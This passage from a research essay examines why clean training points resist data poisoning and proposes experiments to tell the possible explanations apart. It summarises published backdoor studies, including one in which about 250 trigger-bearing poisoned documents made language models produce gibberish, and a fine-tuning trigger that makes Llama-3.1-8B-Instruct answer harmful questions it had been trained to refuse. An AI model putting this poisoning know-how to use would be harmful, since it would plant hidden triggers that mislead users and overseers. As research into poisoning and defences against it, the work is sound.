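If a point's own label counteracts the poison, increasing that label's weight in the training loss should increase the protection, quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the kernel formula. A network that fits the point with a narrow spike and has no penalty on large parameters would fit the label exactly at any label weight above zero, so the protection would jump to its full level as soon as the label had any weight. Most of the informative measurements are therefore at small label weights, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Limited training time would make the jump look more gradual, because a label with a weight of 0.01 also takes longer to fit.

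Published experiments have limited the influence of all examples at once rather than changing the weight of one. Capping each example's loss at 1 reduced the influence of the correct labels. A much tighter cap of 0.001 brought the membership test close to chance without poisoning, but poisoning then raised the detection rate up to threefold. The protection therefore doesn't simply shrink as the cap gets tighter, perhaps because the cap also weakens the mislabelled copies.

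The results with differential privacy are more regular. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a looser privacy setting cut the detection rate from 22.6% to 6.1%, and the strict setting cut it to zero. The own-label explanation predicts this gradual decline, but the noise that this kind of training adds could also hide a difference between members and non-members.

Language models may not show such a regular curve. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* varied the weight of influential fine-tuning examples, and the models' behaviour didn't change in a consistent direction as the weight increased. But that experiment measured the effect on other questions, and an example usually affects its own prediction more than it affects others.

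Distance from the training point is the better way to tell a narrow correction from a broad one. The experimenter adds or removes a training point $t$ and measures the protection at a nearby input $x$ that no network trains on. In kernel regression with a label-only poison,

$$\frac{\text{protection at }x}{\text{protection at }t}=\frac{c}{s}$$

where $s$ and $c$ are the remaining variance and covariance from the kernel calculation. The strength of the poison cancels out, so different attacks should give the same curve. In the earlier examples, the smooth kernel kept 80% of the protection at a close neighbour, while the tall, spiky kernel kept only a third of it right beside the training point.

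For images, the series could start with faint noise and small crops, move to another photograph of the same object, and end with a different object of the same class. Chen and colleagues used photographs of cars from about 100 angles, which would suit the middle of the range. Their experiment varied the distance from a tuned image outside the training set, so it measured how far the attack reached, not how far a correct label protects.

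Chaudhari and colleagues found that poisoning shifts close neighbours and the target by similar amounts, but this doesn't supply the curve either. Their neighbours were randomly altered copies of the target, and they kept only copies on which clean networks behaved much as they did on the target, both with and without the target in training. Choosing neighbours this way helps an attacker, but it excludes copies on which training with the correctly labelled target has little effect. A fair test would choose the copies before looking at any network's predictions.

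### Testing the search

Tramèr and colleagues used the same hand-made poison for members and non-members, so a weak search can't be the whole reason that members resist.

An attacker optimises a poison using particular networks. If those networks trained on the target, they may be so confident about it that the attacker has almost no gradient to follow. An experimenter could design two poisons for each target, one using networks that trained on it and one using networks that didn't, and then test both on victim networks of each kind. If the second poison works better on both kinds of victim, the small gradient on training points is weakening the attacker's search. If both poisons work less well on victims that trained on the target, that training is protecting the target. Both results could occur together.

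Inserting mislabelled copies of the target is a crude but strong attack, so it provides a baseline for judging a search for optimised poisons. In 50 CIFAR-10 attacks, Rosser and colleagues compared their subtle edits with an attack that replaced 100 training images with such copies. The edits did much better than a single mislabelled copy and sometimes rivalled all 100. The targets were test images. Repeating the comparison on clean training points would show whether optimised poisons fall further behind direct insertion when the target is in the training set.

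Searches should also be compared under the same limits on the poisoned data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* attributes its poor result with gradient cancelling to requiring the poisoned images to have pixel values in the normal range.

An attack can also be too strong to help tell the explanations apart. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* starts from harmful gradients and works out data points that would produce them. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data this way reduced neural networks to random guessing. Once accuracy on unseen inputs is at chance, more poison can't lower it much further, but it can still lower accuracy on training points. The gap in accuracy would then close even if training points resisted more at every lower dose. Experiments therefore need several doses, including some that leave predictions partly correct on both groups.

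### Which results would refute each explanation?

The own-label explanation would be less plausible if a label-only poison lowered scores equally on training points and unseen inputs while the network fitted its training points closely. It would also be less plausible if a training point's protection from the poison stayed the same as its weight in training rose from zero. A poison that added copies of the input would be a less decisive test, because the copies reduce the leverage of the correct label.

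Starting confidence cannot fully explain the gap if training points still change less than unseen inputs when the change is measured in log-odds, as the published results suggest they do. It could still explain much of a gap measured in probability or loss. An experiment would rule that out only if the gap stayed the same size after training points and unseen inputs were matched on starting confidence.

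A local fit can't be the main cause if a different photograph of the same object is protected nearly as much as the training image itself. Weak search isn't the cause of a negative attack gap if the gap stays negative while stronger searches greatly increase the effect on tuned points. One improved attack wouldn't settle this, since an even better one might exist.

Some explanations are difficult to separate in practice:

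- **Own label and local fit.** Both make a training point resist through its correct label, and they differ mainly in how far the correction spreads. Measurements at the point alone can't tell them apart if the network fits every label exactly.
- **Own label and starting confidence.** With cross-entropy loss, a label pulls less on a confident prediction, so changing the confidence also changes the label's pull. Squared loss removes this link.
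- **Starting confidence and weak search.** The same factor, one minus the probability of the correct class, flattens the measured effect and weakens the attacker's gradient. Giving both groups the same poison while measuring log-odds removes both problems, but an experimenter who does only one of these may not know which explanation was at work.

Stopping training early does very little by itself to distinguish the explanations, because it simultaneously lowers confidence, weakens the effect of individual labels and gives the attacker a larger gradient.

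### Training length and repeated exposure

The timing of these changes is more informative. Consider an isolated training point in kernel regression, with squared loss and no penalty. After training for time $T$, the weight of the point's own label in its prediction is

$$h_T=1-e^{-\kappa T}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how quickly the model can fit that point. The weight is 10% when $\kappa T=0.1$, 63% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. A model with a low, narrow spike learns the spike slowly, so a protection that appears only near the end of training would suggest a local fit. A broad correction would usually appear earlier and also protect neighbours.

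An experimenter should therefore save networks throughout training instead of testing only the last one. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, rewriting the responses in examples that were supposed to encourage a language model to decline questions often had a large effect early in fine-tuning, which then faded. When the rewritten examples were supposed to discourage declining, the effect could build up slowly and keep growing. Which intervention looked stronger could therefore have depended on when the model was tested. Both measurements used held-out questions, so they don't show how the protection of training points develops.

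Image networks often train on the same data dozens of times, while a language model may see much of its pretraining text only once or a few times. Training on a document once can do little to counteract a poison, and later training may weaken what the model learned from that document. The own-label and local-fit explanations therefore both predict that such a document has little protection, so its attack gap should be close to zero or positive. Text that appears on many web pages would be an exception.

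To test this, an experimenter could insert a clean document into the pretraining data 0, 1, 4 or 16 times, train a model on each version with and without the same poison, and measure the log-probability of the document's text. The document's position would also need to vary, because a document that comes after most of the poison could appear better protected just because the model was trained on it more recently.

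### The study of 250 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues counted exposures to the poison instead of to clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

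The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models in total. They tested each model on 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its continuation, which is high when the text is unpredictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

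The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. In Anthropic's plots, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model began to do so after about 150 to 250, whether it trained on the usual amount of data, half of it or double.

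The number of training steps with poison may matter too. In a separate experiment, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model must take a certain number of successive steps on the poison to learn the behaviour. Training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the attack, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

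The near-constant number is consistent with clean data doing little to counteract the attack. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so extra clean documents don't directly teach the model what to do when it appears. Granziol's kernel formula gives the same pattern if the total ridge penalty, $n\lambda$, stays fixed as the dataset grows. But a clean training point has its own correct answer, and perhaps similar examples that support it, so the 250-document result doesn't imply that 250 documents would change a model's predictions on clean text it had trained on.

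Clean examples may matter more when the attack has no rare trigger. The post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* studies poisons that change a language model's attitude towards a chosen subject, and reports that their success depended on the percentage of poisoned data. Fine-tuning on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as fine-tuning on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the attack might have reached its full effect with 2,000 poisoned examples. A better test would keep those 2,000 and vary only the number of clean examples.

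The 250-document experiments measured the attack's success on held-out text and didn't compare it with success on clean training documents. Making that comparison would take less compute in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning setup. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful questions with refusals and on an equal number of harmful questions followed by a trigger and a harmful answer. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. An experimenter could add or remove individual questions from the refusal set, then test each with the trigger attached. If the model complied less often with the questions it had been trained to refuse, the clean examples would be weakening the attack even on prompts that differ from them by the trigger.

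### How poison builds up during pretraining

Halder and colleagues studied general damage instead of a trigger. They pretrained language models with a controlled fraction $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text and measured how much perplexity on clean held-out text rose, compared with models of the same size and training length trained on clean text. The rise was approximately proportional to a power of $\varepsilon$, and the exponent changed with model size and training time.

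Their theory of this result extends the influence-function picture by adding time. Suppose a poison pushes the parameters steadily along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$. After time $T$, the shift is proportional to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

With a curvature of 1, the shift has almost reached its limit of 1 by time 10. With a curvature of 0.01, it is 9.5 at time 10 and nearly 100 at time 1,000. Longer training therefore lets the poison shift the model further along flat directions. If there are enough very flat directions, the total influence $I(T)$ grows as a power of training time. Halder and colleagues found numerical evidence that a model with about 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens, has the large number of flat directions that the theory needs.

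Apart from a term for poison absorbed before the late checkpoint where the calculation starts, the rise in held-out loss has roughly this form:

$$\varepsilon\,\Gamma\,I(T)+\varepsilon\,B(T)\,I(T)+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2I(T)^2$$

Here $B(T)$ measures what the model still has to learn from the clean data, and it shrinks as training continues. $\Gamma$ measures the mismatch between training and held-out data, and it is zero if the parameters that minimise the clean training loss also minimise the held-out loss.

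The theory covers only held-out loss, but we can apply the same approximation to clean training points. At the minimum of their average loss, a small move in any direction barely raises that loss, so the term with $\Gamma$ disappears for the training points but can remain for unseen inputs. Suppose that $\Gamma=0.2$, $I(T)=10$, $B(T)$ is negligible because training has nearly finished, and the loss has similar curvature for both groups.

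| Poison rate | Rise in loss, unseen inputs | Rise in loss, clean training points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With these invented values, predictions on unseen inputs are damaged five times as much as those on training points at the lower poison rate, but only 1.4 times as much at the higher one. This suggests looking for a negative gap at low poison rates, where the relative difference is largest. The result is an average over the training set, so predictions on individual training points could still change a lot. The $\Gamma$ term also assumes that the poison moves the model in a direction that harms held-out predictions. An attacker would choose such a direction, but random corruption might not move the model that way and could even improve those predictions slightly.

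Repeated passes over a small dataset would probably increase $\Gamma$, because the model would fit details that held-out data don't share. Longer training would also increase $I(T)$, and both increases would tend to make the gap more negative. In a single pass over a very large dataset, training documents and unseen documents are almost interchangeable, so $\Gamma$ could be small and the gap might be hard to detect. Halder and colleagues treat the link between their theory and real pretraining as a hypothesis, and they didn't compare training documents with held-out ones. Their matched pairs of clean and poisoned models would suit that comparison if the experimenter chose the held-out documents at random before training.
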